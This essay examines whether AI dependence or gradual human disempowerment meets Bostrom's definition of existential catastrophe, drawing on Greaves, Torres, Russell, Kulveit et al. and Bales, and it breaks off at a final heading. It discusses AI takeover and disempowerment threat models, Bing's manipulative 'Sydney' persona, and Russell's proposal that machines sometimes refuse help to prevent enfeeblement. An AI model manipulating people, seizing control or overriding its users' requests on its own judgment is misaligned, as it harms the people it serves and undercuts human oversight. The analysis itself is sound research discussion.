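# Is a society that cannot function without AI an existential catastrophe? Bostrom's definition and gradual disempowerment

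## What did Bostrom define?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "existential risk" to mean a risk that threatens the entire future of humanity. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and human extinction is the clearest example. It is much less clear whether the concept covers a prosperous society that could not run for a month without its AI systems. Its people are alive, and perhaps better off than anyone today, but they can no longer keep their society going themselves. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on exactly how Bostrom defined the term, which he did in 2002 and again in 2013.

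### The two wordings

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called a risk existential if a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His better-known definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), covers any risk of the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

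The word "premature" is new. Everything dies out eventually, if only because the universe runs down, and Bostrom did not want to count an extinction that comes after humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential, which he calls an existential success. (The 2002 paper makes the same exception, but in the discussion rather than the definition.) "Desirable" is also new, and it matters more for AI dependence because it puts a value judgement into the definition. Anyone who claims that a potential is gone now has to say which developments were worth having. The change from "curtail" to "destruction" is probably not meant to narrow the definition as well, even though a potential can shrink a lot without vanishing. Elsewhere in the 2013 paper, Bostrom restates the definition as a "permanent and drastic failure" to realise the potential, which is closer to the older wording.

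The second half of both versions requires no deaths. Bostrom (2013) explains it in *Existential Risks FAQ* by comparing survivable catastrophes to a lifetime prison sentence or severe brain damage for an individual. The prison comparison fits a society that cannot function without AI fairly well, since a prisoner for life may be healthy and well fed.

### Extinction only, or more?

People who call existential risk a narrow concept can mean two different things. Some use the term only for the risk of human extinction. That usage is common, and Bostrom noted in 2013 that most discussion up to then had dealt with extinction alone. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes the 2013 definition in full and mentions that it also covers irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios", but treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable for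 the purposes of a review about what could kill everyone. On this usage, a society that depends on AI does not count as an existential catastrophe.

Someone could accept that Bostrom's definition covers more than extinction and still find it too narrow, because it requires the loss to be permanent and drastic. Whether it is too narrow is the open question here. The argument that AI dependence "isn't existential because nobody dies" assumes that only extinction counts as existential, so it fails under Bostrom's definition.

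In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tried to build the best definition based on extinction alone. She started with "extinction of the human species" and added "premature", since our extinction is certain at some point. She replaced "human species" because our descendants might harmlessly evolve into another species, and she ruled out "life on Earth" because people might leave the planet. She arrived at the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, which is close to the first half of Bostrom's definition. She then rejected this definition because it misses cases that seem about as bad, such as a war or pandemic that leaves a remnant at subsistence level for good, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

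In all these examples, future people are few or badly off. Greaves says the missing cases generally involve a massive fall in total welfare, although she allows in a note that a large enough loss of some other value could also count. A comfortable society that depends on AI is neither small nor miserable, so her reasons for extending the concept beyond extinction do not by themselves cover it.

### The grid, and where the weight lies

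Bostrom places existential risks on a chart of all risks, with scope (how many are affected) on one axis and severity (how badly) on the other. Probability is a third dimension, which he does not plot. The 2002 chart had six boxes, combining three scopes (personal, local and global) with two intensities ("endurable" and "terminal"). The 2013 version had fifteen.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
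|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

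Bostrom counts a risk as existential if its scope is at least pan-generational and its severity is at least crushing. Pan-generational scope means that the event affects all, or almost all, future generations. This is broader than trans-generational scope, which requires only that it affect many. Crushing severity means death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". The definition says "at least" because Bostrom allows for worse disasters, which he mentions only in a note. A disaster of cosmic scope would leave the entire part of the universe we can reach unable to produce intelligent life, and one of "hellish" severity would put people in states worse than death.

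In 2002 Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover. In 2013 he classed a short global tyranny as crushing, and only its duration keeps it out of the top row. The possibility of recovery had moved from the severity axis to the scope axis. If the same regime were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed no one.

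The prosperous AI-dependent society is hard to place on this chart. Its scope could be pan-generational, but crushing severity requires a drastic reduction in quality of life, and by assumption its people live well. We can still put it in the top right corner if we measure the reduction against the lives people could otherwise have had. Bostrom must have something like this in mind, because he says that all his non-extinction classes involve "pan-generational crushing", including some in which there are many happy minds. He made the point more directly in 2002, when he explained "terminal" as meaning that the victims are either dead or irreversibly crippled in ways that reduce their potential to live as they aspire to.

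Bostrom gives great weight to a loss that nobody feels, and his reasoning starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he thought most people believe the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Killing everyone would therefore prevent nearly all of the civilised history that could still follow if some people survived and rebuilt.

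Bostrom's conservative estimate of the future at stake assumes no space travel. A population of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. If future minds run on computers and spread beyond the Earth, his lower bound is 10<sup>54</sup> years of subjective experience. The death toll of the catastrophe itself is tiny compared with these totals. The size of the lost future leads him to maxipok, the rule of thumb that one should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

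Parfit's example is about deaths, but the reasoning does not depend on them if the main loss is the future. On Bostrom's account, a change that kills no one is an existential catastrophe if it permanently closes off most of what could have come later, whereas a war that kills 99 per cent of people is not if a full recovery follows. AI dependence is worth examining here only because an existential catastrophe need not involve deaths. The reasoning also relies on a simplified theory of value, in which lives have positive value, the value adds up, and it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Bostrom argues that other moral outlooks also give reasons to avoid existential catastrophe, but concedes that how bad it is may vary substantially between them.

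### Humanity and technological maturity

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. *Homo sapiens* is the only current member, but he sees no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species matches what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that need not be a catastrophe, and permanently preventing any such change might be one. Intelligent machines could in principle count as successors too.

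A civilisation reaches technological maturity when its capabilities give it close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Bostrom's examples of such capabilities are large-scale space colonisation by self-replicating probes, the redesign of human biology, and computers powerful enough to emulate whole human brains or run entirely artificial minds. In 2002 he had instead used the standard of "posthumanity", a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. Technological maturity is defined by a civilisation's capabilities, regardless of what its members are like.

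A civilisation is mature if it could develop and deploy all these technologies easily and quickly should it decide to, even if it has not built or used them. Bostrom adds that a civilisation of superintelligent machines able to do this would already count as mature. A society can therefore be mature even if AI systems hold all the relevant know-how and its human inhabitants have none. The definition applies to the civilisation as a whole and does not specify who within it must understand the technology or give the orders, though the phrase "should it decide to" presupposes that someone or something decides.

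### The four classes

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, based on whether humanity reaches technological maturity and how that turns out. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity (human extinction), survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a bad way (flawed realisation), or reach it in a good way but later come to ruin (subsequent ruination).

Human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe if it happens before humanity reaches technological maturity. One example in the 2002 paper is a superintelligence that wipes us out because its goals were badly specified. It is told to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth afterwards, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and even less likely if the great apes die out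 too. He includes every premature extinction, even one that some theory of value would regard as fairly benign, because his definition doesn't require the outcome to be bad all things considered.

Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present capability and never regains it, for instance because a resource critical for rebuilding is permanently lost. In plateauing, progress levels off short of maturity. A world government could cause this if surveillance and neurochemical manipulation made it impossible to overthrow. In 2002 Bostrom gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where most citizens are content, as a familiar picture of such an order. In recurrent collapse, humanity repeatedly falls and recovers, then goes extinct without ever reaching maturity. Bostrom doubts that a plateau or cycles of collapse and recovery would last. The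 band between the minimum technology needed for survival and full maturity is narrow, and humanity is more likely to leave it, upwards or downwards, over longer periods.

Flawed realisation is the class in which humanity reaches technological maturity "in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed". Bostrom calls a flaw irremediable if it cannot feasibly be put right afterwards, and dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible. In the subclass of unconsummated realisation, humanity has the technology but does not put it to good use. Bostrom's example is a world where machines that lack consciousness have replaced biological intelligence, leaving enormous wealth and, arguably, no one to enjoy it. He also includes less obvious failures, such as a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future, which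 he does not specify.

In the other subclass, ephemeral realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a good state that cannot last. For example, humanity might already be split into factions that no one can reunite, and competition among them then erodes the good state. In subsequent ruination, by contrast, the setup at maturity is sound, but something later wrecks it, such as an encounter with hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes this class mainly for completeness, since he thinks we can do nothing now about what happens after maturity except help humanity reach it in good order.

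### Where a value judgement comes in

Bostrom says the criteria for human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, while those for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are normative. Facts are enough to establish whether humanity has died out or has permanently stopped short of maturity, though they are hard to get because permanence concerns the whole future. Judging whether a mature civilisation has realised only a small part of the attainable value also requires a view about what is valuable.

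Bostrom does not think that relying on value judgements makes the concept useless. "Democracy" is also partly evaluative, but everyone can see that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy. The value judgements matter only in disputed cases. A clear case of flawed realisation is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology that it does not use. Nearly anyone would call that a catastrophe if it were never reversed.

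Bostrom argues that something we do not know to be safe is risky in the sense that matters for decisions, and he applies this to uncertainty about values as well as facts. Even if we know exactly what will happen, we may treat it as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, whether or not it actually would be. People who worry about AI dependence therefore do not need to prove that a comfortable society without control of its own direction is a disaster. A reasonable suspicion is enough to count it as an existential risk, provided the stakes would be large enough if the suspicion were right. Whether the outcome would be an existential catastrophe still depends on whether the suspicion is true.

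The split also means that two societies equally dependent on AI can fall under different tests. A society that never reaches technological maturity has permanently stagnated, however its citizens feel about it. If AI systems bring a society to maturity, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on how much value the society realises.

### Torres's objections

Torres published two essays two weeks apart in 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* and *A New Typology of Risks*. They criticize Bostrom's 2002 definition and the intermediate version of his grid, which appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The 2013 paper was already out, but Torres expressly set aside its new "pan-generational" row, so the criticism may not fully apply to the later wording.

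In 2008 the grid's worst severity was still called "terminal", and Torres pointed out that people could, by stipulation, survive a terminal event. Bostrom had by then replaced the word with "crushing", which removes the oddity. Other complaints still apply. The scope axis mixes space (personal, local and global) with time (the generational rows), so the chart has no natural box for a survivable mutation in one person's germ cells, which affects one individual now and a line of descendants forever. Torres would split scope into a spatial and a temporal part, but the 2013 chart keeps the single axis and adds another generational row. It also keeps "imperceptible" as an alternative to "endurable", although, as Torres argues, an imperceptible harm is simply a very endurable one.

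The charge of tautology is weaker. Torres argued that "permanent" appears twice in the 2008 account, once in the scope (all future generations) and once in the severity (a permanent loss of quality of life). But a loss can be permanent for the people who suffer it, lasting the rest of their lives, without extending to all future generations, as with the short-lived tyranny in the 2013 chart.

The deeper objections are to the definition itself. Torres asked what "intelligent life" includes, and whether it would be a catastrophe if humans died out and chimpanzees survived. Bostrom's 2013 explanation of "intelligent" largely answers this, because chimpanzees have not shown that they can develop science. Torres also asked what "potential" means, and the 2013 wording helps much less with that question. A transhumanist may identify potential with growth and enhancement, while an anarcho-primitivist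 may hold that humanity reaches its potential by returning to hunting and gathering, and Torres saw no facts that could settle the disagreement. Adding "desirable" concedes that the question is one of value but doesn't answer it. This also casts some doubt on the claim that permanent stagnation is a purely descriptive category. Observers can establish that a society never reached technological maturity, but counting this as a catastrophe requires the premise, which Bostrom states in the FAQ and the primitivist rejects, that fully realising humanity's potential for value requires advanced technology.

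Torres then tested the definitions with two stories. In the first, humans slowly evolve into a wiser and kinder species, so *Homo sapiens* is extinct but nothing has gone wrong. Unlike Bostrom's definition, the extinction-only usage wrongly counts this as an existential catastrophe. In the second, someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer, and its copies become superintelligent, exterminate humanity and flourish in space. Because the copies are themselves Earth-originating intelligent life, no potential seems to be lost under Bostrom's definition, even though everyone we know is dead. To fix this, Torres tentatively proposed defining the victims of an existential catastrophe as our current population or any future population that we care about.

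In the first essay, Torres required existential catastrophes to be global, transgenerational and terminal. If "terminal" has its dictionary sense, which the second essay adopts, this would limit the term to extinction and exclude any surviving society, whether or not it depends on AI. In the second essay, Torres accepted that some survivable disasters also count, if they are bad enough and never get better. A permanent totalitarian regime could prevent future lives worth living as effectively as annihilation, and no one could learn from the mistake because, by hypothesis, there is no recovery. The new typology's examples of survivable, lasting, worldwide harms include a significant decline in human cognitive capacities. That is about as close as either author came to describing people who can no longer run the world they live in.

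## What is a society that cannot function without AI?

People can mean three different things by a society that cannot function without AI. The first is dependence, where essential services would fail if AI stopped working. The second is a loss of civilisational capacity, where people can no longer run food supply, energy, medicine, government or research themselves. The third is disempowerment, where people no longer have much influence over the economy, culture and government. These conditions are easy to confuse because they would probably arrive together, but any one of them can exist without the other two.

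Suppose AI systems balance a country's electricity grid second by second. If they all failed tonight, the power would go off. But the country employs engineers who practise running the grid by hand, and they would have most of it working again within weeks. This country depends on AI, but its people still have the skills to run the grid, and their government decides how much power to generate and who pays for it.

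A society can lose its capacity without any AI. If a nuclear war killed most of the world's engineers and doctors, the survivors might go back to subsistence farming and never recover, which Bostrom calls unrecovered collapse. They would depend on no AI systems and answer to no one but each other. Services normally stop when people can no longer run them, so if a society has lost its capacity and its hospitals still work, it must be relying on something other than human skill.

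Suppose an army of AI systems occupies a farming country, imposes its own laws and puts down every revolt. The farmers still feed themselves, and they could govern themselves again as soon as the machines broke down. They have no say in how they are ruled, even though they neither depend on AI nor lack skills. Human conquerors have put many peoples in the same position.

A society could also depend on AI and lose capacity without being disempowered. Citizens who have forgotten how to run a power station might still elect a government whose instructions the AI systems reliably follow, just as a company's shareholders can control it without knowing how to run its factories. This arrangement might not last, since it is hard to supervise work that you do not understand.

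### Dependence before AI

Crops need nitrogen, but they cannot use the unreactive gas that makes up 78 per cent of the atmosphere. In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn that gas into ammonia. After Carl Bosch scaled up the process, farmers were no longer limited to the nitrogen in soil and manure. About half of the world's people now depend on synthetic nitrogen for their food, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017).

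Most published estimates of the share of the world's population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizer fall between 40 and 50 per cent. A more exact figure is hard to reach because better crop varieties, irrigation and machinery also raised harvests over the same period, and because rich countries use much of their harvest for meat and biofuel instead of basic nutrition. Our World in Data's dataset *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) gives 44 per cent for 2000 and 48 per cent for 2008. It also uses 48 per cent for later years, on the assumption that the share has not changed, which fits a separate estimate of 3.8 billion people in 2019.

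This dependence on synthetic fertiliser would be very hard to undo. Beans and other legumes add nitrogen to the soil, but in late nineteenth-century Western Europe they typically yielded less than half as much as staple cereals. Manure only recycles nitrogen that is already in the system, and today's farms have so much manure partly because synthetic fertiliser helps grow the animals' feed.

Hardly anyone, except perhaps Torres's anarcho-primitivist, regards dependence on synthetic fertiliser as a catastrophe. Our World in Data credits the fertiliser with making possible the lives of around 4 billion people. If dependence were enough for an existential catastrophe, one would have happened at some point in the twentieth century and almost nobody would have noticed. A permanent end to fertiliser production would certainly be a disaster, made much worse by the number of people who rely on it.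 Dependence therefore makes a society vulnerable, but it doesn't take away the society's skills or control. People still understand the chemistry, can build and repair the factories, and decide how much to produce.

AI might differ from fertiliser because it can replace judgement as well as muscle or materials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but still needed someone who knew when and how to apply it. AI systems increasingly do both. A farmer whose fertiliser stops working can notice the problem and ask a chemist. If AI systems do the farming, the chemistry and the government's assessment of both, people may lose the skills to notice a mistake as well as to correct it, and they would also be relying on AI for advice about whether to keep using it.

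### Enfeeblement

The worry that people will become unable to look after themselves is older than computers. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), nearly everyone lives underground, alone in a small room, and spends their time exchanging second-hand ideas. A worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, medicine and conversation. A man named Kuno builds up his strength, gets to the surface without permission and sees other people living there. People then lose access to the respirators they would need to follow him, and most of them welcome this. They come to worship the Machine and forget that humans built it. Eventually the system that repairs the Machine breaks down, and the civilisation dies because nobody remembers how to mend anything. Kuno and his mother die hoping that the people on the surface will rebuild.

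Forster's characters depend on the Machine completely, have lost the knowledge to repair it, and live under rules they cannot change. Their dependence and lost knowledge kill them. The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson argues that the narrator is wrong to blame adaptation to machines as such. On this reading, the people die because they have adapted to a narrow and unreliable niche and cannot adapt again when it changes. In the fertiliser comparison, too, the important question is whether people could respond if the thing they rely on failed.

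The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same story to illustrate what he calls the enfeeblement problem, which he also discusses in *Human Compatible* (2019). In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the book, he says that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings because they had to. Schools, grades and Nobel Prizes reward learning mainly because society needs competent people. He thinks the habit of learning might decay very quickly once that need disappears, unless we take steps to protect it. The disasters he names include nuclear war, climate change destroying the biosphere, and a future in which most people have little autonomy or knowledge.

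The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asks in his summary of the book how children who never expect to need a job would become informed enough to work out what they want AI systems to do. People who lost this ability could lose control of AI systems even if the systems worked properly and obeyed every instruction. Russell proposes building machines that take account of people's long-run wish not to become enfeebled. Such machines would sometimes refuse to help, for the same reason that parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

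Russell's forecast depends on why people value learning. He believes it is mostly because learning is useful, but he mentions the alternative view that the value comes from the Enlightenment. If that view is right, people might still value learning after it stops being useful. His forecast is a conjecture about a situation that no society has been in.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards from advanced AI, alongside others such as weaponisation and deception. In the paper's account, know-how erodes as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity "loses the ability to self-govern and becomes completely dependent on machines". The paper compares this to the film *WALL-E*. Its definition combines all three conditions, although the examples above show that they can occur separately.

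They also describe how it could happen. As AI makes more kinds of work faster and cheaper, organisations voluntarily hand over control to keep up with their competitors. Displaced workers struggle to get back into automated industries, and people have little incentive to gain knowledge or skills. The result is a less desirable world in which humans have less control over the future. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that hazards like this contribute to existential risk, which is a weaker claim than that every enfeebled society is an existential catastrophe.

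Their general account of risk helps to explain the connection. They write it as

*Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope*

where the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. They apply the last term to losing control of a powerful AI system, when our ability to cope might be zero. It also fits enfeeblement. If people can no longer do anything by hand, their ability to cope is lower, and the same technical fault does far more damage than it would have done a generation earlier.

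Later work often keeps the three conditions together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an economy run largely by AIs, which leads to enfeeblement and dependence on AIs for basic needs. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts, has a category called "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers delegating key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered and becoming cognitively enfeebled, so we could not tell from a high rating for the category which of these the experts feared. One participant imagined that people would hand their decisions to tools owned by the two leading AI companies, think less critically as a result, and give the owners more influence. In that example, most people lose power to other people, not to the AI systems.

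### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Enfeeblement is mainly about what happens to people's abilities. Kulveit and colleagues start instead with institutions, and ask why economies, cultures and states serve human interests in the first place. They call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to whole societies as well as to AI. The argument has six steps:

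1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing about the systems guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned through deliberate actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human labour and thought in order to work.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
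4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make misalignment in the others worse.
6. If several of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

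The second step contains the paper's main idea. Voting is an example of explicit alignment, because people use it deliberately to steer the government. Implicit alignment comes from the government's need for people. A ruler can ignore an election result, but cannot collect taxes or run the railways if nobody turns up to work. Economies and states have done terrible things, including genocide, but they have always needed people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit. They accept that it is hard to judge how much implicit alignment contributes, because "we have never seen its absence". This also makes the argument hard to test.

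In this argument, the change could come entirely from companies, governments and individuals each doing what suits them, even if no AI system plots against anyone and every system does the job its owner gave it. So Kulveit and colleagues think methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not enough.

#### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. People therefore account for most of the demand and much of the supply. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas provide coffee because it is worth their while, and their customers can pay for it mainly because they also do useful work. If AI does that work, by default most of the money will no longer go to workers, and production will respond less to what they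 want.

The labour share stayed stable through a century of mechanisation, so perhaps it will also survive AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave few such tasks to move into. The strength of this argument therefore depends on how completely AI replaces human labour.

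Firms would have several reasons to replace people with AI. AI systems work without rest, and copying one is much quicker than training a person. Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also describe anticipatory disinvestment, where firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, even before the machines can do the work. This would be an economic cause of the loss of learning that worries Russell, and human capacity could start to decline before anyone depends on AI.

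In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues borrow an evolutionary approach to culture, in which ideas, practices and beliefs compete to spread. Until now, all have needed human hosts. Some, such as recipes and currencies, spread because they help their hosts, and others by exploiting human weaknesses. But a practice that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when the community lost out to its rivals. Printing presses and video cameras changed how culture spreads but still needed people. If AI systems write, select and pass on most cultural material, a harmful ideology might survive without a healthy human population to support it.

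A cultural pattern can spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became part of the training data for later models. Sydney did little actual harm, but a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

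Culture is harder to assess than the economy because it shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. If AI companions and AI-made entertainment changed what people want, the new culture might satisfy those wants perfectly and so count as aligned under Kulveit and colleagues' definition. They acknowledge that preferences depend largely on culture, and reply that we can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but welfare and preference satisfaction are different standards, and their argument switches between them.

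#### The state

States need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan had reason to educate their people even when they were autocracies, and that education helped turn them into democracies two generations later.

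If AI companies generate most tax revenue, a government has less reason to invest in its citizens. Security forces also limit how much a government can harm its citizens, because they come from the same population and individual soldiers can refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would weaken this limit and might allow the state to stop protests before they had any effect. Officials and judges now apply the law with some discretion. If AI systems drafted and interpreted much of the law, it could become too complex for citizens to use without AI assistance.

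The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by external income such as oil revenue. Its government can use the money to keep the army and the elites loyal, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. Profits from AI could have the same effect. The comparison may understate the problem, since even an oil-funded government needs people to serve in its police. For the same reason, we cannot learn from it how a state that needed hardly anyone would behave.

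### Why the systems may not correct one another

States restrain companies today by regulating them, but Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that even a healthy state could restrain a misaligned economy. One is that the channels by which one system influences another work equally well for good and bad purposes. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

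Fixing the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If AI takes people's jobs, the state might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then have money, but depending on the state for it would give the state more leverage over them, and they would lose the leverage they had when the state depended on their taxes. Asking the state to protect people from harmful AI-made culture creates a similar problem, because it gives officials more control over what citizens see and how they understand the world.

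Finally, incentives to reduce human involvement exist throughout society at the same time. Companies want to cut costs, governments want to keep up with rival states, and individuals may want an AI companion that is always patient. They all also have reasons to use their influence in one area to remove obstacles in another. Limiting AI through rules would mean losing some of its benefits, and the greater the loss, the stronger the motive to evade the rules. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's role and strengthening democratic institutions, but they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The case for permanence depends heavily on the feedback loops, and critics doubt that they are this strong.

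### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The process could end in two different ways. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but lose their share of influence. The economy grows rapidly, and people live on investments, government payments or a universal basic income. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Crime may fall and public services may improve. However, a growing share of the economy serves the operation of AI systems and has nothing to do with what people want.

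Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture in such a society with the cultures of Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, yet they remain marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish while losing its influence.

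In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even in a very rich economy. Suppliers might stop maintaining infrastructure that only humans need. Virtual entertainment and drugs that produce pleasant states of mind could still be cheap. The state might treat human decisions as a source of error or a security risk and remove people from decision-making.

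Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If the comparison holds, relative disempowerment could be a step towards absolute disempowerment, but it could also be the lasting outcome.

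This matters for whether the outcome is existential, because the paper supports two different claims. In the sixth step, the catastrophe occurs when people are so disempowered that they may be unable to stay alive. Elsewhere, Kulveit and colleagues treat the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, and say relative disempowerment would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if living standards never fell. Defending the first claim requires evidence that deprivation would follow, while defending the second requires an explanation of what people lose if they live comfortably but no longer make the decisions.

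### What exactly people would lose

Being unable to "command resources or influence outcomes" could mean several different losses. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He writes about AI systems that seize power and sets gradual processes aside, but his distinctions are just as useful for those processes.

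Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains has power over the players, but he does not dominate them, because they have agreed to this and it serves their interests. On one view, being able to control people illegitimately counts as domination even if the ability is never used. A benevolent AI system that could overrule us at any time might then dominate us even if it never overruled us. Bales focuses on cases where the power is used.

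Incapacitation is losing the power to build a good life for oneself, including the power to get food and shelter, form relationships and find something worthwhile to do. Despite the name, it differs from a loss of civilisational capacity. Most people today don't know how to run a power grid, yet they can still live very well.

Disenfranchisement, as Bales uses the term, is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Any human influence counts, even a dictator's whims, so humanity would not be disenfranchised if one person ruled the world through obedient AI systems and nearly everyone else was powerless. Bales also excludes cases where AI systems affect civilisation indirectly by changing what people want, though he thinks they raise similar issues. Kulveit and colleagues would worry about both kinds of case.

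In these terms, relative disempowerment is mostly disenfranchisement without incapacitation, while absolute disempowerment includes both. It is less clear whether either involves domination, since a market that stops meeting human needs has not taken control of anyone in the ordinary sense.

Bales also points out that one party's gain in power is not always another's loss. Domination requires someone to be dominated, but a person can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes more powerful, and so do the patients. More capable AI would therefore leave people less able to live as they want only if there were some further cause, such as competition for limited land. But if AI systems take a larger share of all economic decisions, people must have a smaller one. Relative disempowerment thus follows almost directly from giving AI a bigger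 role, while absolute disempowerment needs an additional argument.

Bales draws a different lesson than Kulveit and colleagues do from the possibility that AI will not need people. Bales suggests that AI systems might control us only within a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to do it but still weak enough that our labour is useful to them or our interference is a threat. Far more capable systems might have little reason to dominate anyone. Kulveit and colleagues see danger in people becoming unnecessary, because institutions have looked after people largely out of need for them. The two views are compatible, since people could be free of domination and still have nobody maintaining their water supply. Bales himself notes that if we have nothing to offer, AI systems have one less reason to avoid harming us.

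### Four cases

These distinctions give four cases to compare with Bostrom's definition. Each is a simplified picture of a whole society.

| Case | What AI does | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence with control kept | Runs essential services and follows human decisions | Choose the society's direction and change it |
| Relative disempowerment | Runs services and makes a growing share of decisions | Live well, with little effect on what happens |
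| Absolute disempowerment | Runs an economy and state that no longer serve people | Very little, and they cannot secure basic needs or freedoms |
| Collapse after AI failure | Has stopped working | Only what they can manage with the skills they have left |

When people depend on AI but keep control, their situation is closest to the fertiliser example. They may still be able to take over if they had to, like the engineers who practise running the grid. Or they may have lost this ability and keep control only because the AI systems do as they ask. The second situation is more fragile, and it is the one that enfeeblement would produce.

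Forster's story depicts collapse after AI failure. This kind of collapse requires both dependence and a loss of capacity, but not disempowerment, so it could happen even to a society that had kept full control of its AI systems, after a war, a cyberattack or a fault that no one knew how to repair. Unlike in the two forms of disempowerment, people would again make all their own decisions, though many of them might not survive. How bad the collapse was in the long run would depend on whether the survivors could relearn what their ancestors had known.

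## Does Bostrom's classification have a place for a slow loss of control?

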